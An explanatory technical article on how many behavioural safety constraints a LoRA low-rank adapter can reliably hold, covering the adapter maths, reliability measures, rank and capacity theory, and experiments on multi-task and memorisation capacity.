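# How many separate behavioral constraints a low-rank update can reliably carry

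## Low-rank updates and what counts as one constraint

A low-rank update is a small addition to the weights of a trained language model that lets developers change what the model does without retraining all of it. The original weights stay as they were, and a pair of much smaller matrices supplies the change. The best-known technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced at Microsoft in *LoRA* (2021). Because the update fits in a separate file, it is well suited to a safety patch, a small module that corrects one unsafe behavior of a model already in use. A released model may need many such corrections. How many separate rules one update can hold before some of them fail, interfere with each other or damage the model is an open question, and part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as one rule.

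### From weight matrix to adapter

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplication by weight matrices. A weight matrix $W$ with $d_{out}$ rows and $d_{in}$ columns turns a list $x$ of $d_{in}$ numbers into a list $Wx$ of $d_{out}$ numbers, each a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$. The entries of $W$ are the weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well.

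Fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each fine-tuned variant is as large as the original model. Hu and colleagues put each variant of GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights, at 350 gigabytes, so a hundred variants would take up 35 terabytes.

LoRA freezes $W$ and trains only the difference:

$$W' = W + BA$$

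Here $B$ has $d_{out}$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $d_{in}$ columns, and $r$, the rank, is far smaller than either dimension. For an input $x$, the layer now returns $Wx + BAx$. (In practice, a constant factor in front of $BA$ sets the strength of the update.) Multiplying by $A$ reduces the thousands of numbers in $x$ to $r$ numbers, and multiplying by $B$ expands those to $d_{out}$ numbers. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of the method by the AI company Thinking Machines, writes the same product as a sum of $r$ pieces, $b_1a_1^T + \dots + b_ra_r^T$. Each piece adds the direction $b_i$ to the output, in proportion to how far the input points along $a_i$. For any input, the update can therefore change the layer's output only by a combination of those $r$ directions. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the base model.

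$A$ has $r \cdot d_{in}$ entries and $B$ has $r \cdot d_{out}$, so the update has $r(d_{in} + d_{out})$ trained parameters, while full fine-tuning would train $d_{in} \cdot d_{out}$. For example, a 4096 by 4096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 update to it has 16 × 8192 = 131,072 parameters, which is 1/128 as many, and doubling the rank doubles that count. The product $BA$ is still a full 4096 by 4096 matrix, so it can change all 16.8 million weights, but the low rank prevents it from changing them independently of one another.

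An adapter, the complete set of trained matrices in one update, normally covers many weight matrices. *Rank 16* describes the update to each matrix, so it is a poor guide to the adapter's total size. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) lists 17.9 million trained numbers for a rank-16 adapter on the attention matrices of Gemma-2-9B, or 0.193% of the model's roughly nine billion weights. By Thinking Machines' count, even a rank-1 adapter has about 3 million trained numbers when it covers every weight matrix of the similar-sized Llama-3.1-8B.

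Because the update is added to the weights, an operator can merge $BA$ into $W$ before deployment without slowing the model, subtract it later to restore the original model, or swap in a different pair of matrices.

### What counts as one constraint

A behavioral constraint specifies a condition, how a model must respond under it, and the boundary where the rule stops applying. For example, when a user asks an assistant on a pharmacy's website for a dosing plan above the daily maximum (the condition), the assistant must decline and refer the user to a pharmacist (the response). It must still answer questions about ordinary doses and about why the maximum exists (the boundary). People tend to forget the boundary when they write rules, but without it, a model that refused to discuss medicines at all would comply.

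Developers who publish their rules spell out the boundaries. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company's public rulebook illustrates its principles with short sample replies, often to hard prompts near a decision boundary. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The right reply provides the plan, and first asking the user to justify the venture ethically is a violation. The rulebook also separates hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from defaults, which give way to other instructions. Anthropic likewise keeps a list of hard constraints for its Claude models, including a ban on significant help with a bioweapons attack. The boundary of a default includes the permission to override it, so a modest rule about tone may be more complicated to store than a flat prohibition.

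Such rules are hard to count because one heading can cover many of them. "Refuse help with weapons" is one rule if one condition covers every case (the answer would help somebody hurt people with a weapon) and the response is always the same refusal. But a developer who works out the policy in detail will soon want different responses for different cases. Questions about nerve agents get a refusal, whatever profession the user claims. Questions about hunting rifles get advice on cleaning and storage, but none on conversion to automatic fire. A quarry operator who asks about blasting is referred to the licensing authority. A novelist gets help with a plot involving a bomb, but no instructions for making one. With enough cases like these, the same heading covers fifty rules, each with its own condition, response and boundary.

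Constraints are independent when nobody could derive the condition and response of one from the others. If a model that has learned forty-nine of the weapons rules obeys the fiftieth without training on it, the fiftieth adds nothing to what the update must carry. One can test for this by leaving a rule out of the training data and seeing whether the model follows it anyway. The result depends on the base model, because a model with a good concept of weapons can fill in cases that a weaker one has to learn one by one. OpenAI describes something similar in its rulebook, which advised earlier models to show their work on hard calculations, a habit that later models picked up in training. A rule that the base model already obeys uses none of the update's capacity. A count of constraints therefore applies to a particular rule set and base model, and may not transfer to another model. It also leaves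 out whether the rules share a response, which affects how much rank they need.

Researchers who study rules written into a prompt face the same difficulty, although they can at least count the lines. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) points out that existing tests vary the mix and difficulty of instructions along with their number, and that the field has no common unit of load. A report that an adapter held thirty rules means little unless it also lists the rules.

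Most of the available evidence counts edited facts rather than behavioral constraints. It comes from work on model editing, which changes weights to alter particular answers. *EAMET* (2025), for example, treats an edited fact as a subject, a relation and a target output, such as a company, the relation "chief executive" and a person's name. A fact like this is easier to store than a rule about an open-ended range of requests, because its condition is narrow and the response is a few fixed words. But facts are also arbitrary. A model can't work out a new chief executive's name from general understanding, while a rule of conduct can draw on concepts the model already has. A count of stored facts therefore can't be converted into a count of rules.

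Fine-tuning researchers count tasks rather than behavioral constraints. Hu and colleagues define a task as a dataset of paired inputs and outputs, such as articles and their summaries. Whoever switches on a summarization adapter has already decided that the input needs summarizing, so the adapter does not have to tell which inputs to summarize and which to leave alone. The number of training examples is an even worse proxy for the number of constraints, since a thousand examples may teach one rule or fail to teach it.

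Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, note that some benchmarks use "constraint" and others use "instruction" for the same thing, usually a demand that applies to the whole answer, such as a word limit. They also describe a scheme that sorts combined instructions by structure. A behavioral constraint is closest to its "Selection" type, in which the right action depends on a condition, so the model can fail either to recognize the condition or to carry out the response correctly.

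### Four tests of reliability

An update reliably carries a constraint if the model follows the rule on unseen cases and reworded inputs, behaves as before on unrelated inputs, and keeps its earlier rules and general ability. Model editing has similar standard measures, but they were designed for edits to facts and are mostly more lenient.

Unseen cases come from the whole range of the condition, so a weapons rule taught with rifles and pipe bombs has to hold for a crossbow. Editing papers use "reliability" in a weaker sense. In *HoReN* (2026), it is the rate at which the model gives the target answer to the very prompt used for the edit. That is a fair start for a fact, but for a rule it shows only that the model remembers its training examples. OpenAI gives two reasons to expect a gap between behavior on training examples and on unseen cases: no training process covers every situation,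 and a model can produce the right output in training for unintended reasons. For example, a model that has learned to refuse whenever the word "bomb" appears will pass tests that use that word but fail when a user writes "device" instead.

Rewording changes how a request is expressed but not what it asks for. In model editing, generalization is measured on paraphrases of the original prompt. A safety rule also has to hold when a request is translated, framed as role-play or spread over several messages. Some users will deliberately reword a request until something works, so a success rate averaged over random paraphrases overstates how well the rule holds up against them.

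An update has spillover when it changes answers outside its boundary. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) measures locality as the share of prompts outside what it calls the editing scope on which the model's prediction stays the same. It compares the model after each edit with the model just before it, while *HoReN* compares the final model with the original. Small drifts that go unnoticed at each step can add up to a large one, which only a comparison with the original will show. The measured spillover also depends on which prompts are tested, since a weapons rule is unlikely to change answers about French grammar but may well change answers about kitchen knives.

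To check whether earlier rules survive, all of them must be tested again at the end. *HoReN* does this for facts, scoring every edit on the model after the last edit. General ability needs separate tests, such as reasoning or coding. *EAMET* includes a fluency score that drops when the text repeats itself too much, which is a simple check for gross damage.

### Many constraints at once

These measures are averages over edits, and a high average can coexist with a set of rules that almost never holds in full. Harada and colleagues separate the two quantities for instructions in a prompt. Let $s_i^j$ be 1 if the model follows instruction $j$ in prompt $i$ and 0 if it does not, with $m$ prompts and $n$ instructions in each:

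$$\text{instruction-level} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} s_i^j \qquad \text{prompt-level} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\prod_{j} s_i^j$$

The product is 1 only if every instruction holds. Joint reliability, the probability that all constraints hold at once, corresponds to the prompt-level figure.

The same problem arises in a machine that stops when any one part breaks. If the parts fail independently, the machine's reliability is the product of the parts' reliabilities, according to the reliability handbook of NIST, the US standards agency. By the same calculation, fifty rules at 99% each all hold with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%. For all fifty to hold with 95% probability, each needs a reliability of $0.95^{1/50}$, or about 99.9%.

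| Number of rules | All hold, at 95% each | All hold, at 99% each | All hold, at 99.9% each | Rate each rule needs for a joint 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.5% | 98.98% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% | 99.49% |
| 50 | 8% | 60.5% | 95% | 99.90% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% | 99.95% |

The combined pass rate depends on which tests the 99% refers to. Suppose each of fifty rules has a 99% chance of passing each of three tests, which cover unseen cases, rewordings and inputs the rule should leave alone. If these failures too are independent, all fifty rules pass all three tests only 22% of the time. To be 95% confident that a rule is 99.9% reliable, a tester needs about 3,000 test cases in a row without a failure, for each of the fifty rules.

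Instructions in a prompt usually all apply to the same answer, but when rules are conditional, a question about rifles triggers only the rifle rule out of the fifty. The 60% is the chance that all fifty rules hold in a round of testing where each rule gets one case that meets its condition. A user who only asks about rifles sees 99% reliability, while 60% is the relevant figure for a developer responsible for the whole set.

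The assumption that rules fail independently is convenient but often doubtful. Many rules depend on detecting the same thing, so a model that fails to detect the harm in a disguised request will break every rule that relies on detecting it. Many also call for the same response, so a trick that stops the model from refusing disables every rule that calls for refusal. Rules in one adapter also share its few directions, which later training may damage. For instructions in a prompt, *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) traces joint failures to shared features of the output (a wrong sentence count breaks every rule about sentences) and finds that failures are otherwise nearly independent. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) instead attributes failures to interference between instructions. Neither paper settles whether rules trained into shared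 weights fail independently, but there is more reason to expect linked failures there than among instructions in a prompt.

How often all the rules hold together depends heavily on how their failures overlap. With fifty rules at 99% each, the full set holds 99% of the time if all the failures fall on the same 1% of rounds. If no two rules ever fail in the same round, as might happen when training trades one rule off against another, the failures cover 50% of rounds and the set holds only half the time. Independent failures give 60%, near the bottom of that range. The target of 99.9% per rule hardly depends on the overlap, because fifty failure rates of 0.1% add up to at most 5%.

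Correlation does change how failures cluster, though on average half a rule breaks per round in all these cases. When failures are independent, a bad round usually has only one broken rule. Bad rounds are rare when failures are fully shared, but all fifty rules break in them, and an attacker who learns what triggers them can produce one at will. Each rule's pass rate is the same either way, so a tester has to record which rules fail together.

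## Does the rank set the number of constraints?

An adapter's rank does not, in general, determine how many constraints it can hold. An adapter of rank $r$ can change a layer's output in only $r$ independent directions, but one direction can serve dozens of constraints that call for the same response, so a rank-16 adapter can hold more than sixteen. Even a handful of constraints can be impossible to satisfy at any rank if they make conflicting demands on overlapping inputs.

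### The argument and its premises

The conclusion follows only if four things are true:

- Every constraint is a demand on one linear layer: when the input is $k$, the update must add $v$ to the output.
- Every such demand uses up one of the update's $r$ directions.
- The update must meet the demand exactly.
- No other part of the model can help.

The claim that every constraint needs its own direction is false by ordinary linear algebra. The other premises describe a system much simpler than a language model. A real adapter changes many matrices with nonlinear steps between them, and an answer only has to score higher than the alternatives.

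### One linear layer

Suppose there are $n$ constraints. Let $k_i$ be the list of numbers that reaches the layer when a request meets condition $i$, and let $v_i$ be the change in the layer's output that makes the model respond as the rule requires. With the $k_i$ as the columns of a matrix $K$ and the $v_i$ as the columns of $V$, the update $\Delta W = BA$ has to satisfy

$$\Delta W K = V$$

Assume that the conditions are linearly independent, meaning that no column of $K$ is a weighted sum of the others. (This is a property of vectors inside the model. Two rules that nobody could derive from each other may still produce nearly parallel vectors.) One exact solution is then

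$$\Delta W = VK^+ \quad\text{with}\quad K^+ = (K^TK)^{-1}K^T$$

because $K^+K$ is the identity matrix. A product of matrices never has a higher rank than any of its factors, so this solution has at most the rank of $V$. For the same reason, every $\Delta W$ that satisfies the equation has at least the rank of $V$, since $V$ is the product of $\Delta W$ and $K$. The smallest possible rank is therefore exactly the rank of $V$, which is the number of linearly independent responses. The number of conditions drops out.

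The rank of an update to one layer limits how many independent responses it can produce, but not how many conditions can trigger them. Suppose a weapons policy has fifty rules, of which forty require a refusal and ten require a referral to the licensing authority. $V$ has only two different columns, so rank 2 is enough. It may still be enough if a few rules require both a refusal and a referral, provided the vector for the combined response is close to the sum of the other two. But fifty rules with fifty unrelated responses need rank 50, so a rank-16 update to this layer can't satisfy them all.

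A rule's boundary adds inputs for which the layer's output must not change. If these protected inputs are the columns of a matrix $P$, the update must also satisfy $\Delta W P = 0$. This appends columns of zeros to $V$ without changing its rank, so protecting these inputs needs no extra rank. A low rank even helps, because a rank-16 update to a layer with 4,096 inputs has no effect on a 4,080-dimensional subspace of the input space.

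Protecting inputs from the update uses up input directions. A solution is certain only if the conditions and the protected inputs are together linearly independent. A layer with 4,096 inputs has room for 4,096 independent vectors, so fifty conditions leave 4,046 for protected inputs. Ordinary text produces far more inputs than that, so in practice an update can keep its effect on most of them small but not exactly zero.

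### What a close boundary costs

A layer with four inputs is enough to show the effect. Let $e_1$ stand for a request to convert a rifle to automatic fire, $e_2$ for a request for a nerve agent and $e_3$ for one about a pipe bomb, each a unit vector along its own axis. All three must produce the refusal $v$. The smallest update that does this is

$$\Delta W = v\,(1,\ 1,\ 1,\ 0)$$

The update has rank 1 and satisfies three conditions. The fourth coefficient can take any value, because none of the three requests has a component along $e_4$.

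Now add a question about cleaning a rifle, which the model must go on answering. It resembles the conversion request, so let its vector lie 10 degrees from $e_1$, in the plane of $e_1$ and $e_4$. That makes it $p = (\cos 10°,\ 0,\ 0,\ \sin 10°)$, or about $(0.985,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.174)$. Under the update above, this harmless question receives 98.5% of the full refusal. To bring that to zero, the fourth coefficient $a_4$ must satisfy

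$$\cos 10° + a_4 \sin 10° = 0$$

which gives $a_4 \approx -5.67$. The row $(1, 1, 1, -5.67)$ has a length of 5.93, compared with 1.73 before. The rank is still 1.

| Angle between the condition and the protected input | Fourth coefficient | Length of the row |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 1.73 |
| 45° | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 30° | −1.73 | 2.45 |
| 10° | −5.67 | 5.93 |
| 5° | −11.43 | 11.56 |
| 1° | −57.29 | 57.32 |

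Close boundaries therefore cost update size before they cost rank, and a large update does damage elsewhere. An input along $e_4$, which the smaller update left alone, now gets a push away from refusal more than five times as strong as the refusal itself. Rewording also becomes riskier. A conversion request that lands 5 degrees from $e_1$, halfway to the cleaning question, gets only half the intended push. (Growing weights are a known problem in models that researchers edit many times.)

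Protecting $e_4$ as well would remove the conversion rule, because $e_1$, $p$ and $e_4$ lie in one plane, and an update that has no effect on $p$ and $e_4$ has none on $e_1$ either. Increasing the rank would not restore it. The solution is to apply the update in another layer, where the two questions about rifles may be further apart.

### More associations than directions

Models pick their next token by comparing scores, so the layer's output doesn't have to equal $v$ exactly, as long as the right token scores highest. This tolerance matters because a space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions but can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular.

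Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that a low-rank matrix can store many more associations than its rank. Each association pairs an input with the output it should retrieve. They represent the inputs and outputs as random vectors and add one rank-1 matrix per pair, so a stored input retrieves its own output strongly and all the others faintly. A $d \times d$ matrix can store only $d$ pairs if the inputs are exactly perpendicular. With random inputs, it can store a number proportional to $d^2$, and a matrix of rank $m$ can store a number proportional to $m \cdot d$, in both cases ignoring logarithmic factors. Each unit of rank can therefore store closer to $d$ associations than to one. The theorem leaves out the constants, so it can't be used to calculate how many associations a rank-16 adapter can store.

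The faint outputs are a form of interference, and Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, calculate when it becomes fatal. With $n$ stored pairs, the right output scores about 1, while the wrong ones have random scores with a spread of about $\sqrt{n}/d$. The highest wrong score is then about $\sqrt{2n\log n}/d$. It reaches 1 when

$$d^2 = 2n\log n$$

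This limit is provably exact for wide layers of full rank: some matrix can retrieve every pair when there are slightly fewer pairs than the limit, but none can when there are slightly more. The logarithm arises because each correct output must score higher than every other candidate. If it only has to rank among, say, the top tenth of candidates, the logarithm disappears and a matrix can meet this looser standard for nearly all pairs in a larger set. Capacity therefore depends on how strictly outputs are judged, and a safety rule that has to withstand deliberate rewording needs a strict standard.

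In *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) find that, for $n$ associations and layer width $d$, the achievable value of $n\log n/d^2$ is 0.50 at full rank, 0.46 at half rank and 0.31 at quarter rank. By this formula, a rank-1024 matrix in a layer of width 4096 could hold about 400,000 associations. They prove that matrices can reach these values, but for limited ranks they have ruled out higher values only in a simplified version of the problem. The proof also assumes that the rank stays a fixed fraction of the width as layers grow, so it is a poor guide to rank 16.

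The best matrices achieve this by scoring each right output only slightly above its highest competitor. That margin is enough for storing a fact, but a small change in the input could easily make a rule stored this way fail.

The comparison with rules is less direct when rules share a response, because Nichani and colleagues assume that every input has its own output. They note that the capacity of a linear layer may otherwise fall to about $d$. The weapons example shows why. Whether the layer pushes toward refusal depends on a single row of coefficients, such as $(1, 1, 1, -5.67)$, whatever the rank of the whole matrix. Giorlandino and colleagues recount the classical result that a single artificial neuron with $d$ coefficients can sort a number of random cases proportional to $d$. At width 4096, one row can therefore sort thousands of cases into refuse or allow, whether the matrix has rank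 1 or rank 16. Rules that share a response need little rank, but their conditions and boundary cases must all fit within the limited capacity of that row.

Like an edited fact, an association also applies to a much narrower range of cases than a rule does, so hundreds of thousands of associations could correspond to far fewer rules.

### Many matrices and nonlinear layers

An adapter usually changes many matrices at once, and Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, treat them together. They assume that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the model's outputs respond linearly, which earlier experiments had supported for many language tasks, though not all. Suppose the training data impose $M$ numerical requirements, which is the number of examples times the number of outputs per example. Then there is a best-fitting update whose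 rank satisfies

$$\frac{r(r+1)}{2} \le M$$

so the rank needed grows no faster than the square root of the number of requirements. Fifty requirements need at most rank 9, and 5,000 need at most rank 99. They also prove that with slightly more rank than this, and a tiny random change to the training objective, gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor solution.

The result again depends heavily on what counts as one requirement. A rule that only fixes how far refusing should outscore complying adds one requirement per prompt. If a rule instead fixes the score of every token in a vocabulary of 100,000, a single position in one reply adds 100,000 requirements, which alone raises the bound on the rank needed to 446. Protected inputs also add requirements. The inequality gives a rank that is always enough, so a particular rule set may need a much lower one.

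When nonlinear steps separate the layers, a deeper frozen network can make do with a lower-rank update. Zeng and Lee (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* that LoRA on every layer of a fully connected network can reproduce any smaller target network exactly if the rank is at least the frozen network's width times the ratio of the target's depth to the frozen network's depth. For width 4096 and a four-layer target, that is rank 1024 with sixteen frozen layers and rank 512 with thirty-two. For transformers, they prove that a rank of half the embedding size is enough to turn a model into any other of the same size, or rank 2048 at width 4096. These ranks cover every possible target, including ones unrelated to what the frozen model does. Adding a few dozen rules to a model that already understands the requests should need a much lower rank.

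A sharper question is how much rank a particular behavior needs. Conangla Planes (2026), in *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?*, answers it for attention, the operation that sets how much weight the model gives to each token in its context. The analysis starts from a large update that already produces the wanted attention pattern and asks how closely one of rank $r$ can copy it. Directions that the task's inputs never activate can go at no cost, however large they are. The calculation therefore weights the large update by how strongly typical inputs activate each direction, and then measures the strengths $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of the directions that result. What a rank-$r$ copy leaves out is

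$$T_r = \sum_{j>r}\sigma_j^2$$

The smallest achievable error $E_r$, measured as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of attention probabilities, then satisfies

$$c\,\min\!\left(T_r, \sqrt{T_r}\right) \;\le\; E_r \;\le\; \min\!\left(\tfrac{T_r}{4}, \sqrt{2T_r}\right)$$

under assumptions about the inputs and the target, which also determine the constant $c$. If the strengths are 3, 1 and 0.1, for example, the upper bound is 0.25 at rank 1 and 0.0025 at rank 2, so a third direction would add almost nothing.

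The lower bound is much less useful. In a sample calculation in the paper, the two bounds differ by a factor of about 20,000, so the theory can often show that a rank is enough but rarely that it is too small. The theory also covers only attention probabilities and gives no bound on the error in the model's final output. Averaging over typical inputs creates a further problem for safety rules. A rule against helping with nerve agents may apply to one request in a million, so its direction gets almost no weight, and a copy that looks excellent on average may have dropped the rule. Developers who compress an adapter this way would have to include enough dangerous requests in the inputs they average over.

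The same paper gives two more reasons not to infer a limit from the rank setting. Attention scores come from multiplying two projections of the text, called queries and keys, so updating both allows a combined change of rank up to $r_Q + r_K$, or 32 for two rank-16 updates. Attention that is close to all-or-nothing can also need less rank than matching its exact scores would require. In one artificial family of examples, matching the scores for 30 contexts takes rank 30, but rank 20 can approximate the limiting attention pattern to any desired accuracy.

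### Redundant tasks and shared capacity

Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, derives a limit from information theory. Suppose $T$ tasks with correct answers $Y_1, \dots, Y_T$ all rely on one shared signal $Z$. In a LoRA adapter, $Z$ is the list of $r$ numbers that the matrix $A$ produces from the input. Let $I(Z;Y_t)$ be the number of bits that $Z$ provides about the answer to task $t$, and let $C$ be the most bits that $Z$ can carry about the input. Then

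$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(Z;Y_t) \;\le\; C + \Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(Y_t) - H(Y_1,\dots,Y_T)\Big)$$

where $H$ is entropy, roughly the average number of bits it takes to write an answer down. The term in parentheses is the redundancy of the tasks. If two yes-or-no questions always have the same answer, each takes one bit to write down, but so do both together, and the redundancy is one bit. One bit in $Z$ then answers both questions. If the answers are unrelated, the redundancy is zero and $Z$ has to carry two bits.

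For independent tasks that need $b$ bits each, the inequality becomes $C \ge Tb$, so the capacity must grow linearly with the number of tasks. If it doesn't, the average task gets at most $C/T$ bits, and adding tasks eventually hurts some of them however well the training goes. Khan links this to rank by adding random noise to $Z$, without which its capacity would have no finite limit. If the total strength of the signal relative to the noise is at most $S$, then

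$$C \le \frac{r}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{S}{r}\right)$$

so $C$ grows at most in proportion to the rank. Khan concludes that the rank has to grow roughly linearly with the number of distinct task directions.

This doesn't mean one rule per unit of rank. $C$ measures the information that passes through the adapter on each input, whereas storage capacity, which other researchers measure in bits per parameter, is how much information training can store in its weights. The difference is large for rules that rarely apply. If each rule applies to one request in a thousand, detecting whether it applies takes only about 0.011 bits per request. Fifty such rules need less than 0.6 bits in total, and the inequality doesn't rule out even a rank-1 adapter carrying that much. It is much more restrictive for rules that affect every answer, such as those about format and tone.

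### Experiments with shared and separate adapters

To test the theory, Khan trained adapters for BERT, a small language model from 2018, on short texts labeled with emotions. Each of the twelve most frequent labels was one yes-or-no task with its own output layer. One setup trained a single adapter for all twelve labels. The other grouped labels that required similar weight changes into six clusters and trained one adapter per cluster, with the six ranks adding up to the single adapter's rank. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

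| Total rank | One shared adapter | Six clustered adapters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.744 | not possible |
| 8 | 0.708 | 0.821 |
| 12 | 0.738 | 0.805 |
| 16 | 0.734 | 0.804 |
| 24 | 0.596 | 0.809 |
| 32 | 0.682 | 0.813 |

Clustering clearly helped, but the table doesn't suggest that the shared adapter needed more rank, since its score was lower at rank 32 than at rank 4. At a total rank of 8, at least four of the six clustered adapters had rank 1, which was evidently enough for about two labels each.

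Other results in the paper's appendix suggest that training is the main problem. In an earlier version of the test, a single shared adapter of rank 4 scored 0.725 with ordinary training and 0.903 with PCGrad, a method that removes the conflicting parts of different tasks' weight updates. The PCGrad score is well above any in the table, even though it came from one adapter with half the smallest rank used with clusters. Using clusters also mattered more than how they were chosen. Random clusters averaged 0.800 at rank 8, against 0.821 for clusters of similar labels, a difference that could be due to chance.

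The averages also don't show that some individual scores fell. At rank 12, clustering raised the score for amusement from 0.564 to 0.809 but lowered the one for optimism from 0.653 to 0.585.

On eight tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the differences were much smaller. At a total rank of 32, the shared adapter scored 0.712, the clustered adapters 0.722 and separate adapters for each task 0.727. The shared adapter scored 0.712 at rank 2 and 0.715 at rank 64, so a 32-fold increase in rank barely changed its score.

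Evidence from other work is mixed. *From Isolation to Alignment* (2025) compares several elaborate multi-adapter designs with a single ordinary adapter, given a higher rank so that it has a similar number of parameters. The single adapter did about as well, and its results improved steadily with rank on several base models. The components of one multi-part design had largely learned the same things, and Khan's inequality implies that sharing has little downside in that case. *Scalable Multi-Task Low-Rank Model Adaptation* (2026), by contrast, reports that performance drops severely when systems with a separate module for each task handle some 15 to 25 tasks or more. The strongest fifth of the modules' directions showed 89% alignment between tasks, and the weakest half only 3%. Much of what distinguishes one task from another may therefore lie in the weak directions, while sharing and interference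 are both most likely in the strong ones, where tasks overlap.

Khan's experiments also specify in advance which label the system has to judge, whereas a model has to detect when a safety rule applies.

### Choosing a rank

If too little rank makes some rule sets impossible, a developer might simply choose a high one. Arunan J (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation*, calculates what that costs in training data. Let $r^*$ be the rank that the ideal update would have, $d$ the width of the layer and $n$ the number of training examples. Below $r^*$, the update lacks directions it needs, and more data can't make up for them. From $r^*$ upward, the expected error grows in proportion to

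$$\frac{rd}{n}$$

because ordinary training uses the surplus directions to fit noise in the examples. In a simulation with $r^* = 4$, the error fell from 0.462 at rank 1 to 0.334 at rank 4 and then rose to 1.831 at rank 32. A method that penalizes unnecessary directions stayed at 0.265 from rank 4 upward, so high rank is harmful only without such a penalty.

Results on real models are only partly consistent with this. Arunan J fine-tuned two small models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, on 500 examples at ranks from 1 to 128, for a total of 168 runs. In classifying the sentiment of film reviews, RoBERTa peaked at 90% accuracy at rank 32 and dropped to 65% at rank 128, while DistilBERT did best at rank 8. In recognizing paraphrases, DistilBERT's loss rose and fell across ranks, and the difference between the best rank and rank 128 could be due to chance. All runs used the same learning rate and the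 same scale factor for $BA$. With those settings, a higher rank also makes each training step change the weights more, so some of the drop at rank 128 may come from steps that were too large.

For a set of rules, the one-layer calculation suggests that $r^*$ is close to the number of independent responses. If so, doubling the number of responses doubles the number of examples needed for the same average error. A new rule that reuses an existing response does not change $r^*$, but it still requires examples of its own condition and of the permitted requests closest to that condition.

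## How much an adapter can store

A LoRA adapter can store roughly 2 to 3.4 bits for every parameter it trains. An ordinary rank-16 adapter on a model with 7 billion parameters therefore has room for about 80 million bits, or ten megabytes, which is enough for the text of a very long rulebook. Yet in one experiment, after a model's adapter had learned only ten new facts, the model failed hundreds of questions it had always answered correctly before. Other limits are therefore likely to apply before storage runs out.

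### Counting bits with random tokens

Ordinary text is a poor test of storage, because a model can often guess how a sentence continues without having stored it. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) avoided this problem in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* by training adapters to memorize random tokens. Each training sequence has 64 tokens, all drawn with equal probability from a list of 2,048. Since 2,048 is $2^{11}$, one token takes 11 bits to write down and a sequence takes 704 bits. No sequence helps to predict another, so a model that predicts one better than chance must have stored something about it.

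A model that gives a sequence $x$ the probability $p(x)$ can encode it in $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits. The number of bits stored about the sequence is the saving compared with 704:

$$m(x) = \max\big(0,\; 704 + \log_2 p(x)\big)$$

If training raises the probability of a sequence from $2^{-704}$ to $2^{-204}$, the adapter has stored 500 bits of it. An adapter's capacity is the most bits it stores on any of the training sets, which vary in size. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, a rank-16 adapter stored 620,000 bits of a training set that contained 1.4 million bits, and 653,000 bits of one that contained 5.8 million. About four times as much data raised the total by only 5%, so the adapter was close to full.

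| Update to the 2.2-million-parameter model | Trained parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLP matrices, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on attention matrices, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |

Results on larger models were similar. Rank-1 adapters stored 2.0 bits per parameter on Qwen2.5-1.5B and up to 2.5 on Qwen2.5-0.5B. Tan and colleagues extrapolate to a 7-billion-parameter model, where a rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers has about 40 million parameters and would store about 80 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. They call this a lower bound because the measurements on the Qwen models were still rising when training stopped. But they tested no model larger than 1.5 billion parameters,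 so the figure for the larger model is an educated guess.

Overloading an adapter can make it lose information it could otherwise have stored. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a rank-1 adapter stored 98% of the information in 800 random-token sequences, 93% in 1,600 and 54% in 3,200. With 6,400 sequences, measured storage was zero. The adapter may still have learned a little about each one, because the measure counts only improvement beyond chance. The base model was trained on real text, so it starts well below chance on random tokens, needing about 1,068 bits per sequence. If rules behave the same way, an overloaded adapter would weaken all of them instead of dropping the last few.

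### Placement, rank and training length

The three adapters with about 37,000 parameters in the table show that capacity depends on where an adapter acts as well as on its parameter count. The adapter on MLP matrices, which process the list of numbers for each token separately, stored 51% more than the one on attention matrices, which do not. On Qwen2.5-0.5B the gap was more than fourfold, 2.27 bits per parameter against 0.53, although the attention adapter was sensitive to the learning rate and better settings might have narrowed the gap. Tan and colleagues point out that an MLP update changes the model's internal state at a position directly, whereas an attention update acts through averages over earlier positions.

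Thinking Machines found the same ordering with real training data. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-128 adapter on the MLP matrices did better than a rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices, though each had about 250 million parameters. Adapting the attention matrices as well as the MLP ones brought no further benefit. Many older adapters cover only attention, as Hu and colleagues recommended, so their rank is an even poorer guide to how much they can store.

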